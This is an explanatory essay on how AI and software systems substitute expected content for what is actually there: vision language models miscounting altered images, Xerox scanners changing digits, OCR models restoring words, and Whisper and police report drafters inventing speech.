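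There are two reasons for caution. An image generator had drawn the fifth leg onto each animal, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. The full model could also tell four plain rectangles from five only 65.5% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so this suggests that the model was weak at counting to begin with.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put worked examples before the question in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. The examples included a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a picture of a two-legged parrot with the answer "2". They make clear that the task is to report what is visible. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model to count, so if they correct an error, the model could probably already count.

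With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, gained 27.2 points in accuracy on altered pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The tasks covered legs, colors, the shapes of road signs and the positions of objects. A smaller version, Qwen3-VL-32B, gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the format of the answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. But the examples may have worked partly as a warning that pictures could be altered, since about half of them showed altered things.

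Not every model responded this well. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one ordinary and one five-legged animal as examples, its accuracy on animals rose from 0.2% to 1.8%, and in some replies it disputed the labels. When they then added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, the model gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but it was right only 8.3% of the time. Most of its answers were some other wrong number, which showed that it could not count the legs even when it stopped giving the usual answer.

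Other results also point to weak counting. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Wang and colleagues found that worked examples helped less with four or five legs than with fewer, and did not reliably help models count sets of 8 to 16 plain shapes. The evidence for habit is therefore strongest for small numbers, where most models can count but often don't. With larger numbers, habit and weak counting probably both cause errors.

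### Attention to the counted parts

A vision language model divides a picture into small patches. As it produces an answer, it gives each patch a weight, called attention, that determines how much the patch contributes at that step. The weight of patch j is

w(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

where z(j) is a relevance score that the model computes for the patch, and the sum runs over all the patches and words in the input. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one part of a picture means less for everything else. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

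Alzahrani and colleagues had marked the altered feature in each picture by hand, so they could measure how much attention it received when the model answered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because a large, conspicuous extra leg might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

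The researchers tested for a cause by changing the attention directly. They added log α, with α set to 2 or 3, to the score z of each relevant patch, which multiplies exp(z) by α before the weights are calculated. If the counted parts had 10% of a head's attention, setting α to 3 raises their share to 25%, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. In some versions of the test, they also hid the rest of the picture from the selected heads.

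Accuracy on altered pictures rose in all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average. The change added no information to the input, so the models must already have had some evidence that they were not using. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures, and it is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best. Too little attention to the right area of the picture appears to explain only part of the error.

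Wang and colleagues got a larger effect by weakening the habit instead. They used a tool that translates the numbers for each patch into approximate words, and blocked the patches whose words named the animal, such as "peacock". Across the ordinary and altered leg-counting pictures, this raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches helped less. These results are better evidence of a cause than the attention measurements, and they suggest that recognising the animal interferes with counting its legs. They also fit the effect of removing the background in VLMBias.

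By contrast, accuracy stayed about the same when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names like "parrot" with "animal" in the questions. The picture alone was enough to make the models answer with the usual number.

### What helps, and by how much

Most simple remedies have small effects. The table gives the average change in accuracy on altered pictures, in percentage points:

| Change | Test | Models | Gain |
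|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the background | VLMBias | 5 | +21.1 |
| Asking the model to double-check its answer | VLMBias | 5 | +2.7 |
| Telling it to rely only on what is visible | VLMBias | 5 | +1.9 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | CounterCount | 16 | +4.3 |
| Warning that pictures may be altered | CounterCount | 16 | +4.3 |
| Switching on step-by-step reasoning | CounterCount | 4 | +3.8 |
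| Strengthening attention to the counted parts | CounterCount | 14 | +3.3 |

Blurring helped much less than removing the background, although both make the subject harder to recognise. The two tests used different models and pictures, so the figures are not directly comparable. Alzahrani and colleagues also point out that a sharp leg in a blurred picture may still be recognisable as a bird's.

The warning to "count only what you actually see" is the most practical of these remedies, because it requires no knowledge of where the odd feature is. It raised the models' average to 53.8%. If the main problem had been that models took "How many legs does this dog have?" as a question about dogs in general, the warning should have removed most of the errors.

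Training may help more than instructions. Vo and colleagues tested Moondream-2B, a two-billion-parameter model trained to mark the position of each item it counts. The researchers counted the marks, and the total was right for 74.4% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which can also mark positions but doesn't always do so, was right 90.1% of the time when it did. The much larger commercial models had averaged 2.1% on the same pictures.

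The skill did not carry over to the altered game boards, where Moondream was right only 1.8% of the time. But its success with legs shows that the pictures contain enough detail for even a small model, and that making a model find each leg can largely overcome the habit of reporting the usual number.

### Reasoning and the newest models

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main tests, so the 49.5% average doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 can do when they reason first. The researchers tested reasoning only on four open models, two small and two larger, with a single run each. The 3.8-point gain from reasoning is a rough estimate and may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

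The older results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. Three of the five original models in VLMBias could reason before answering, and they did only slightly better than the other two. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7% overall. It was right about 84.7% of the altered chess positions but only 4.8% of the altered animals. It may be more likely to check a chessboard piece by piece than to count the legs in a photograph of a dog. The model o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions, perhaps because they looked too easy to need any.

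Accuracy rose with the length of reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues describe the decline as overthinking. It could also occur because models reason longest about the hardest pictures.

Newer models do well on general tests of pictures. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* with little reasoning and 94.0% with a lot, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.3% with little reasoning. The newest systems would therefore probably also beat the older scores on altered pictures, but Claude Sonnet 5's results show that a high score on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee a high score on altered ones. Neither VLMBias nor CounterCount includes Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing both models on CounterCount with reasoning on would show how much of the problem remains.

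### Where the unusual item is the one that matters

An obvious objection is that nobody needs software to count the heads of a five-headed giraffe. Strange pictures are rare, and the usual answer is often the better guess when the evidence is unclear. A model that gives the usual answer will cause little trouble for someone who wants captions for holiday photographs.

Correcting this habit can also make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Worked examples raised Qwen3-VL-235B's leg-counting accuracy by 29.4 points on altered animals but lowered it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. At those rates, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are altered (6.3 / (29.4 + 6.3) ≈ 0.18), and a collection of real animal photographs would contain far fewer.

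The objection is much weaker for inspection. A factory photographs circuit boards to find the one with a missing part, and a model that reports the usual number of parts would be right about almost every board but fail to detect the faults. Models in CounterCount also overlooked missing parts more than any other kind of change. Missing parts are common outside the laboratory too. Three-legged dogs, for example, are much easier to find than five-legged ones.

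*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) notes that vision language models are entering image analysis in medicine, manufacturing and measurement. The study tested an optical illusion and found a similar split, in which the model contained accurate information but gave a distorted answer. Warnings did not remove the distortion.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to practical use by including brain scans from real patients. Magnetic resonance imaging can record the same slice of a brain in several ways, and a tumor may look dark in one type of scan and bright in another. The researchers replaced the tumor area in 250 scans with the same area from another type of scan. A model that examined the tumor would detect the mismatch, while one that relied on the rest of the brain would report an ordinary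 scan.

Most adults could not spot this change, so missing it is not a common-sense error, though it may well have the same cause. The picture does not test diagnosis either, since no real scanner would produce it. The other pictures showed everyday and industrial objects, fashion logos, and things with missing or extra parts. Across all five groups, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question.

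Sun and colleagues then gave the models a close-up of the altered area. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from an enlarged view, and GPT-5 gained 4.5 from a cropped one. Five of the six open-weight models did slightly worse even with the better of the two views. For the brain scans, enlarging the area raised average accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the usual answers by 10.5 points. About half of that reduction went to unclear answers instead of correct ones. The researchers made the close-ups from the known position of each change, which a working inspection system would first have to find.

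## The Xerox scanners that changed numbers

On 24 July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox office scanner was changing numbers on the pages it scanned. A scan usually replaces the paper document, so its reader can't check it against the original, whereas anyone who has the photograph can catch a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog.

Kriesel and others at a company scanned a building plan that showed each room's floor area in a small box, then printed the scan. According to his account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the printout gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it an area of 14. The wrong figure was easy to read and sat neatly in its box. Comparing the printout with the original plan revealed wrong areas in three places.

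A WorkCentre 7535 made the same mistakes every time, so scanning the plan twice and comparing the results would not have exposed them. A WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. Kriesel also found a cost table, scanned weeks earlier, in which a 65 had become an 85. That error stood out because the figures in such tables normally rise from one line to the next.

### How a 6 becomes a perfectly sharp 8

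An A4 page scanned in black and white at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. To save space, the Xerox machines stored pages in JBIG2, an image format that takes advantage of the fact that the same shapes recur all over a page of text. The method has four steps:

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, roughly one per character.
2. It compares the patches and groups those that look alike.
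3. It stores one patch from each group.
4. For every other patch in the group, it stores only a position and a reference to the stored patch.

To display the page, a program pastes the stored patch into each position, so a table with 200 eights needs only one picture of an 8.

The risk lies in the second step. Two printed 8s never produce exactly the same pixels, because ink and paper vary, so the software has to tolerate small differences. Most compression programs have a setting for how similar two patches must be, as PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* explains, and if it is too loose, a 6 can end up as a reference to an 8. Here are the two digits on a grid of 35 pixels:

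```
   8              6
. # # # .      . # # # .
# . . . #      # . . . .
# . . . #      # . . . .
. # # # .      # # # # .
# . . . #      # . . . #
# . . . #      # . . . #
. # # # .      . # # # .
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in three pixels. If the software tolerates two differing pixels, it stores both digits. If it tolerates three and has already stored the 8, it discards the 6 and puts a copy of the 8 in its place. A price of 65 then becomes 85. The new digit is sharp because it is a picture of a real 8 from elsewhere on the page.

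Small print and low resolution make such mix-ups more likely, because fewer pixels separate one digit from another. In Kriesel's test font, 7-point Arial, a digit is only about 14 pixels tall at 200 dots per inch. But he found that the machines also replaced digits that were clearly readable on the original.

A lossless version of JBIG2 avoids such errors by also storing the difference between each character and the patch that replaces it, so the display program can restore the three pixels. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's code, but he inferred that the machines skipped this step.

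An image-quality check for blur, faint print or stray marks would miss the false 8, which has none of these. Software that converts the scan to text would correctly read it as an 8. Without the paper original, a reader can find the error only by comparing the number with something else, such as the size of the room next door or the previous line of the table.

### Eight years without a public report

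The bug was eight years old when Xerox confirmed it in August 2013. Resellers' figures suggested that hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use, yet Kriesel knew of no earlier published report. Some readers may have noticed a wrong number and blamed whoever typed it, in which case there would be no record of the scanner's error.

The fault went unreported for so long that it limits the claim that people readily notice machines' common-sense errors. A large room labelled 14 square metres next to a small one labelled 22 contradicts what any adult knows about space, but an invoice that says 85 instead of 65 contradicts nothing the reader knows. The same fault produced both kinds of error, and probably far more of the second. Even on the building plan, a person had to read two labels and compare the rooms to notice the mistake. Kriesel remarks that the pages look right until one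 reads the numbers.

People also had little reason to suspect a scanner. *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014), a post on a numerical analyst's blog, added scanning and photocopying to three sources of error its author already knew.

Xerox knew about part of the risk. Its manuals and a note in the machines' web interface warned that the setting for the smallest files, called "normal", could substitute characters. But the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem. Those who visited were amazed to see it, and they reproduced it on their own machines.

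### Xerox's explanation, correction and repair

Kriesel told Xerox about the errors on 25 July and published his findings a week later, still without a solution. On 6 August, Francis Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, attributed the problem to a combination of compression level and resolution. He recommended the factory setting, "higher", and pointed to the warning in the web interface.

Kriesel largely accepted this at first. In *Conference call with Xerox*, his report of a call that day with Tse and vice president Rick Dastin, he wrote that the substitutions were not a bug, because the "normal" setting deliberately gave up accuracy for smaller files. Somebody at the company where he found the errors had apparently changed the setting. He still objected that nobody could prove that a page stored this way was correct, and according to his notes Tse agreed, calling it "a probablistic thing".

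The next day, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, Dastin told customers who used the factory settings, "You will not see a character substitution issue." A customer replied on 8 August that two of his machines still changed characters at those settings, and even at the highest quality. Xerox looked at his images and answered that it was confident they showed something else.

On 9 August, Kriesel reproduced the errors at the "higher" setting and 300 dots per inch, above the factory minimum of 200. Two days later he found them at the highest quality too, as he describes in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. That evening Dastin withdrew the assurance. He wrote that substitutions were much less likely at the factory and highest settings but could still happen because of a software bug. Xerox (2013) then described errors at the factory settings as "unlikely" for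 normal office documents in a question-and-answer sheet. The company also said that the problem affected only scanning to digital files, not ordinary copying or printing.

Xerox repaired the fault by switching off pattern matching. Kriesel tested the patch on 19 August and saw no more substitutions. Xerox released the first versions three days later. In the comments on *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013), one customer reported that the patch would not install on one of his machines. Because Xerox had no central list of customers, Kriesel could not tell how many machines remained unrepaired. The patch did not correct pages scanned earlier, and if the owner had thrown away the paper, nobody could recover the original numbers.

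From 16 March 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) prohibited federal agencies from using pattern matching for scans with legal significance, as Johnson (2015) reports in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*. The ban included the variant that also stores the differences. According to a later edition of the guideline (BSI, 2017), even correctly written software of this kind cannot provide legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original.

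The guideline covers offices that destroy the paper after scanning it. It suggests automatic quality checks, including tests for blank pages, poor image quality and a wrong page count. None of these would detect a digit wrongly changed to an 8, which is a good reason to ban the method instead of relying on inspection.

### Models that correct what is printed

Kriesel had switched off optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text, so OCR was an unlikely cause of the changed numbers. Newer OCR systems can make substitutions too, however. Traditional OCR programs identify characters mainly by their shapes, but many newer systems are vision language models, in which the preceding words also influence the next one. These models can therefore replace a printed word with a more likely one, much as they can give the usual number of legs instead of the number visible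 in a picture.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues tested this on 1,455 clearly printed pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page, for example by scrambling the inner letters of a word, and asked 15 systems to transcribe the altered pages. A system that turned "prbolem" into "problem" had restored the expected word instead of copying the printed one.

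The table gives results for scrambled English words. The last column multiplies the first two:

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Restored, as a share of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
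| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the middle column as a share of all the altered words, which makes the error seem much more common than it is. Most models copied most of the scrambled words correctly. Gemini-3-Flash never restored one, so a vision language model can avoid this error.

The scrambled words also caused errors in the text around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on unaltered pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with scrambled words. On a typical page, that is about 16 errors in the unaltered words instead of two.

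In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but none in which random letters had replaced the originals. It restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. This fits the idea that the model restores only words that are still recognisable. Its attention was often higher for the altered word than for the normal one, so overlooking the word does not explain the error.

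Compression can make the habit worse. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues studied DeepSeek-OCR, a model that condenses a page into a small set of numbers before reading it. When they replaced the magazine title "Speaker" with "Squeaker", the model wrote "Square". At its strongest compression, its precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% on random letters. At a weaker setting, it fell from 98% to 62%, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, lost about five points, falling to 89.5%. Few real documents consist of random letters, so these figures show how much the model relies on familiar language, not how often it misreads an ordinary page.

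Replacing a misprint can be useful to someone who only wants the gist, but it is a fault in a contract, a medical record or an old text whose exact spelling matters. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar weakness with printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters, all five vision language models produced text that differed more from the page than the traditional systems' output did.

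The Xerox software chose substitutes by comparing shapes on a single page. It had no information about which number was likely, so it could give a large room an absurdly small area. A language model's substitutions come instead from patterns in its training data and tend to match what a reader would expect. They are harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense.

### Wrong digits in current systems

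Context helps less with numbers, because little in a sentence makes one digit more likely than another. In an example from *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test on financial documents, a model changed 21,429,000 to 21,829,000. The expert who checked the page still judged that the model had done well overall.

Common accuracy scores give a similar impression. One wrong digit on a page of 3,500 characters is an error rate of 0.03%, whether the digit is in a footnote number or the amount due. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore argues that one overall character error rate is not enough for financial documents, where how serious an error is depends on what the text is for.

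The strongest recent AI systems still misread digits. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, which are models that can search files and use other software, on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, answering correctly in 64.8% of its attempts, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 60.0%. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure.

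One question asked for the balance of an unemployment fund in 1945. The correct figure is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is faint and looks like a 6. The agents gave the version with a 6 in 16 of 30 attempts and the correct figure in 11. A person might well misread the digit too. As with the building plan, other numbers on the page show which digit is correct. Receipts of $9,010,689,947.62 minus withdrawals of $2,331,391,540.17 equal the figure with the 8.

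The researchers chose figures that such totals could confirm, so other documents may not allow a similar check. Asking the agent again is a poor substitute, because in 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. The WorkCentre 7535 similarly repeated its mistakes on every scan of the plan.

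## The officer who became a frog: errors in turning speech into reports

In December 2025, a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told a television station about a report in which an officer turned into a frog. A program had written the report from a body-camera recording with the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Anyone who read the report would notice the mistake, whereas a misread digit in a table can go unnoticed for years.

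The department was trying out two report-writing programs, according to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. Code Four came from a start-up, and Draft One came from Axon, which makes the Taser. The sergeant, Rick Keel, said the software saved him six to eight hours a week.

Accounts differ on whether the frog came from a real call or a demonstration. In FOX 13's story, the frog report came first. Keel later staged a traffic stop so the reporter could see whether the software would produce another strange result, and that report was "fairly normal", though it needed corrections. Some later versions blurred the two events. Vice's *An AI-Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* placed the frog in a routine traffic stop. Tangermann's *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed* blamed Draft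 One, although FOX 13 had not named the program responsible, and described the staged stop as a disaster.

So the frog report did not come from the staged stop, and it may not have come from Heber City either. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes Police Chief Parker Sever telling the city council a very similar story in late October, before his department's trial began. In his version, the report came from police in West Jordan, another Utah city, where his son-in-law works. The film was "like, 'Harry Potter'", and the report also mentioned a magic book that granted wishes. It seems more likely that one story changed in the retelling than that software made the same mistake in two Utah departments within a few weeks. The department, the film and the date remain uncertain. In both versions, the software treated dialogue from a screen as part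 of the event.

### From the microphone to the signed report

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, describe how Axon's system produces a report. Most of them work for the company. The process has four steps:

1. A body camera records the encounter.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft.
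4. The officer edits the draft, signs it and submits it.

Some information is lost at every step. An officer in a living room can see the television and tell that a voice is coming from it, but Draft One uses only the sound. Axon had experimented with describing the video too, but its chief executive told Murphy and O'Brien (*Cops are using AI to write reports*, 2024) that some of the results were insensitive. Code Four uses sound and video, which might help it identify a television if the camera is pointing that way.

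A plain transcript contains even less information than a recording. It omits the film's music and the tinny sound of a loudspeaker, leaving only words and perhaps a label for each speaker. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when several people talk at once, the software may label part of one person's speech as another's. In a police report, that could change who made a threat. A television adds more voices, and nothing in an ordinary transcript marks them as fictional.

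Suppose an officer asks a witness a question just as a film character shouts, "You've turned into a frog!" In the transcript, the line can look like the witness's reply. The language model then writes its account of the incident from the transcript alone. A person would conclude from the words that they came from a film, and a language model could in principle do the same. But Axon wants the draft to reflect only what is in the transcript, and following this rule closely gives a model little basis for leaving out the line about the frog.

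Axon also told Murphy and O'Brien that it had turned down the model's "creativity dial" to make it less likely to invent things. That probably does little to prevent errors involving film dialogue, because the words are in the transcript and the mistake is about who said them and why.

Officers like the software partly because it includes so much. In Oklahoma City, a draft about a search for suspects gave the color of their car. Another officer had mentioned the color on the recording, but Sergeant Matt Gilmore did not remember hearing it. The software can add a line from a television to a draft in the same way.

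When the model lacks information, such as what a suspect looked like, it writes "INSERT" in the draft where the officer needs to fill it in. These markers show where information is missing but don't identify doubtful sentences, so the frog sentence would probably not have been marked.

### Speech that nobody spoke

The words about the frog came from a film, but speech recognisers can also write whole sentences when nobody is talking. Researchers have mainly studied this in Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can download. Its large-v3 version still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month (Zolkepli, 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*). Kulkarni and colleagues do not name the recognisers that Axon uses, so results for Whisper show how such errors arise but do not measure Draft One's errors.

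Whisper has an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text a word or part of a word at a time. At each step the decoder calculates

p(next word | sound, words so far)

for every word it could write. When someone is speaking clearly, the sound makes one word far more likely than the rest. A humming refrigerator gives little support to any word, so the probabilities depend mostly on the model's prior about what people usually say. The right response is to write nothing, but training has mostly rewarded the decoder for writing fluent text. Once it has written "thanks", the words "for watching" become likely, and a complete sentence follows.

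As a partial safeguard, Whisper also estimates the probability that a stretch of sound contains no speech, and its standard software can discard the text when that estimate is above 60%. However, the same decoder produces both the estimate and the text.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of silence, noise and other non-speech audio. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited a group of volunteer subtitlers. The researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

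When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 recordings, Whisper invented text for 11.6% of the 10-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second ones. The invented text often changed with the length too, so the kind of sound mattered less than one might expect.

### Koenecke's study of Whisper in 2023

Recordings without speech are a severe test, because most people use a transcriber on conversations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invented text in interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers divided the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

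Made-up text often changes from one run to the next, while transcripts of real speech stay much the same. The researchers therefore looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than a human transcript. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented speech in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and the words "he killed a number of people". The invented text was often fluent and followed an accurate transcript of what the person had said.

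The rate of inventions was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, recordings of speakers with aphasia had no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the others. Inventions were more likely in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise, even after the researchers accounted for aphasia, age and other differences.

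The real rate in 2023 was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invented text that was the same both times. Barański and colleagues' results suggest this may matter, since Whisper often uses a few stock phrases.

By December 2023, Whisper was inventing text in only 12 of the 187 segments. That spring, it had done so in 312 of 374 transcripts of the same segments, so chance cannot explain most of the improvement. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to a Whisper update. They also found no comparable inventions when they ran the segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, and another system might fail on different recordings.

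### Measurements from 2026

Zolkepli tested three versions of Whisper in September 2026, along with two that a Malaysian group had trained further. The group's training data included sounds without speech, to teach the models to stay silent. The table gives each model's false alarms and the share of short spoken phrases that it transcribed correctly:

| Model | Words written for silence | Words written for other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
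|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

These false-alarm rates are much higher than Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4% because none of the clips contained speech. The figures for silence are rough, since they come from only 42 clips of room noise.

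The Malaysian turbo model had the fewest false alarms but missed more than half of the spoken phrases. Zolkepli argues that it had only learned to write less, not to detect silence. A report made with such a model could leave out a threat that someone made instead of inventing one, and the omission may be harder to notice.

To reduce both errors, Zolkepli trained large-v3 on sounds without speech and on clips in which a synthetic voice really says phrases such as "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%, and its average error rate across 58 languages rose. The same process synthesized the spoken phrases for both training and testing, so the gain may be smaller for real voices.

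In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) tested Whisper with its no-speech filter on. Large-v3 still produced text for 44% of a set of environmental sounds and 76% of a set of city sounds. The small version did so for 24% and 12%, so a larger model is not necessarily safer. The researchers cut large-v3's rates to 8% and 3% by altering the decoder's internal numbers when speech seemed doubtful. The method also rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the model and test.

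Newer recognisers may share the problem, because developers have trained several of them on Whisper's transcripts. Before training, they usually remove text that Whisper invented, but Zolkepli points out that this also removes the examples from which a new model could learn to write nothing when there is no speech. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test those models, and the makers of at least one of them, Canary-1B-v2, added sounds without speech to its training data.

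A simpler remedy is to run a separate voice detector first and give Whisper only the parts with speech. In Barański and colleagues' test of speech surrounded by noise, a good detector cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%, and deleting common invented phrases as well lowered it to 6.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error.

None of these remedies would have kept the frog out of the report. Film dialogue is real speech, so a voice detector would let it through, and a better recogniser would transcribe it more accurately.

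### The sentence that nobody questions

An officer who reads the draft will delete the frog, but an ordinary wrong sentence is much harder to notice. In a recording studied by Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker described a girl calling her father to rescue a cat from a tree. Whisper added "That's my daughter" to the transcript. In a police report, that addition could falsely suggest a family relationship, and nothing about it would look odd.

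The language model can also misinterpret an accurate transcript. People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has asked whether a draft might present this as agreement or even a confession. Common sense is little help in catching this error, because people do agree and confess to things, so the officer has to remember the conversation or replay it.

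Officers cannot always catch a draft's errors from memory. Gilmore did not remember hearing the color of the suspects' car, so he would have had no reason to object if the software had taken it from a television or the wrong speaker. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defense lawyers, told the Park Record that a draft might also change what an officer remembers, so that the officer later repeats the software's account in court.

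Officers make mistakes in their own reports too. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told Murphy and O'Brien that it was an open question whether people or software write more reliable reports.

In Axon's own study, Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts rate 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with the system's help. The assisted reports scored higher for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate whether the reports matched the recordings, so a fluent but false sentence could score well on every measure.

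### Axon's safeguards

Before submitting a draft, an officer must edit or delete every "INSERT" and sign a statement. The default statement is that the officer has reviewed the report in detail and is willing to testify to its accuracy. These steps make it harder to submit a draft without opening it, but an officer can fill the gaps without checking the rest of the text. EFF also found that Axon had told one department about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

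An optional setting puts obvious errors into each draft and makes the officer remove them. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* mentions a video in which Axon's chief executive acknowledged that most agencies leave it off. Heber City also left it off, and Sever told the Park Record that he had not known about the setting. The nearby Summit County Sheriff's Office considered it essential and used it in a 90-day trial. Checking the drafts reduced the time savings, and the office decided that Draft One was not worth the money.

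The setting adds obvious errors like the frog, which usefully tests whether an officer has read the draft. But an officer who removes them all might still miss a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker. Professionals can miss plausible errors in a machine draft even when they are trying to check it.

Careful checking also takes some of the time the software is supposed to save. Axon's users estimated that they saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and did not keep it, according to Techdirt, which wrote in the headline of *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) that the reports don't save time. Sever remains enthusiastic, and said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes.

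### The missing first draft

Draft One's draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so nobody can compare drafts with signed reports to see how many errors officers correct. An Axon manager said the company discards the drafts "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The system's log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed.

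EFF objects that if a signed report contains a false statement, no record shows whether the officer or the software wrote it. An officer could blame the software for a lie, or take the blame for the software's mistake. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that police have long kept only the final report and that officers are fully responsible for it. An Axon employee compared the draft to earlier versions of a word-processor document, which police do not have to keep.

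The comparison with a word processor is weak, because an officer using one writes every version, while Draft One's software writes the first. Axon has a better point about responsibility, since officers who sign a report are answerable for every sentence in it, whoever wrote it. The body-camera recording may also show that a sentence is false, but it can't show whether the officer or the software wrote it, or how often officers let such errors through.

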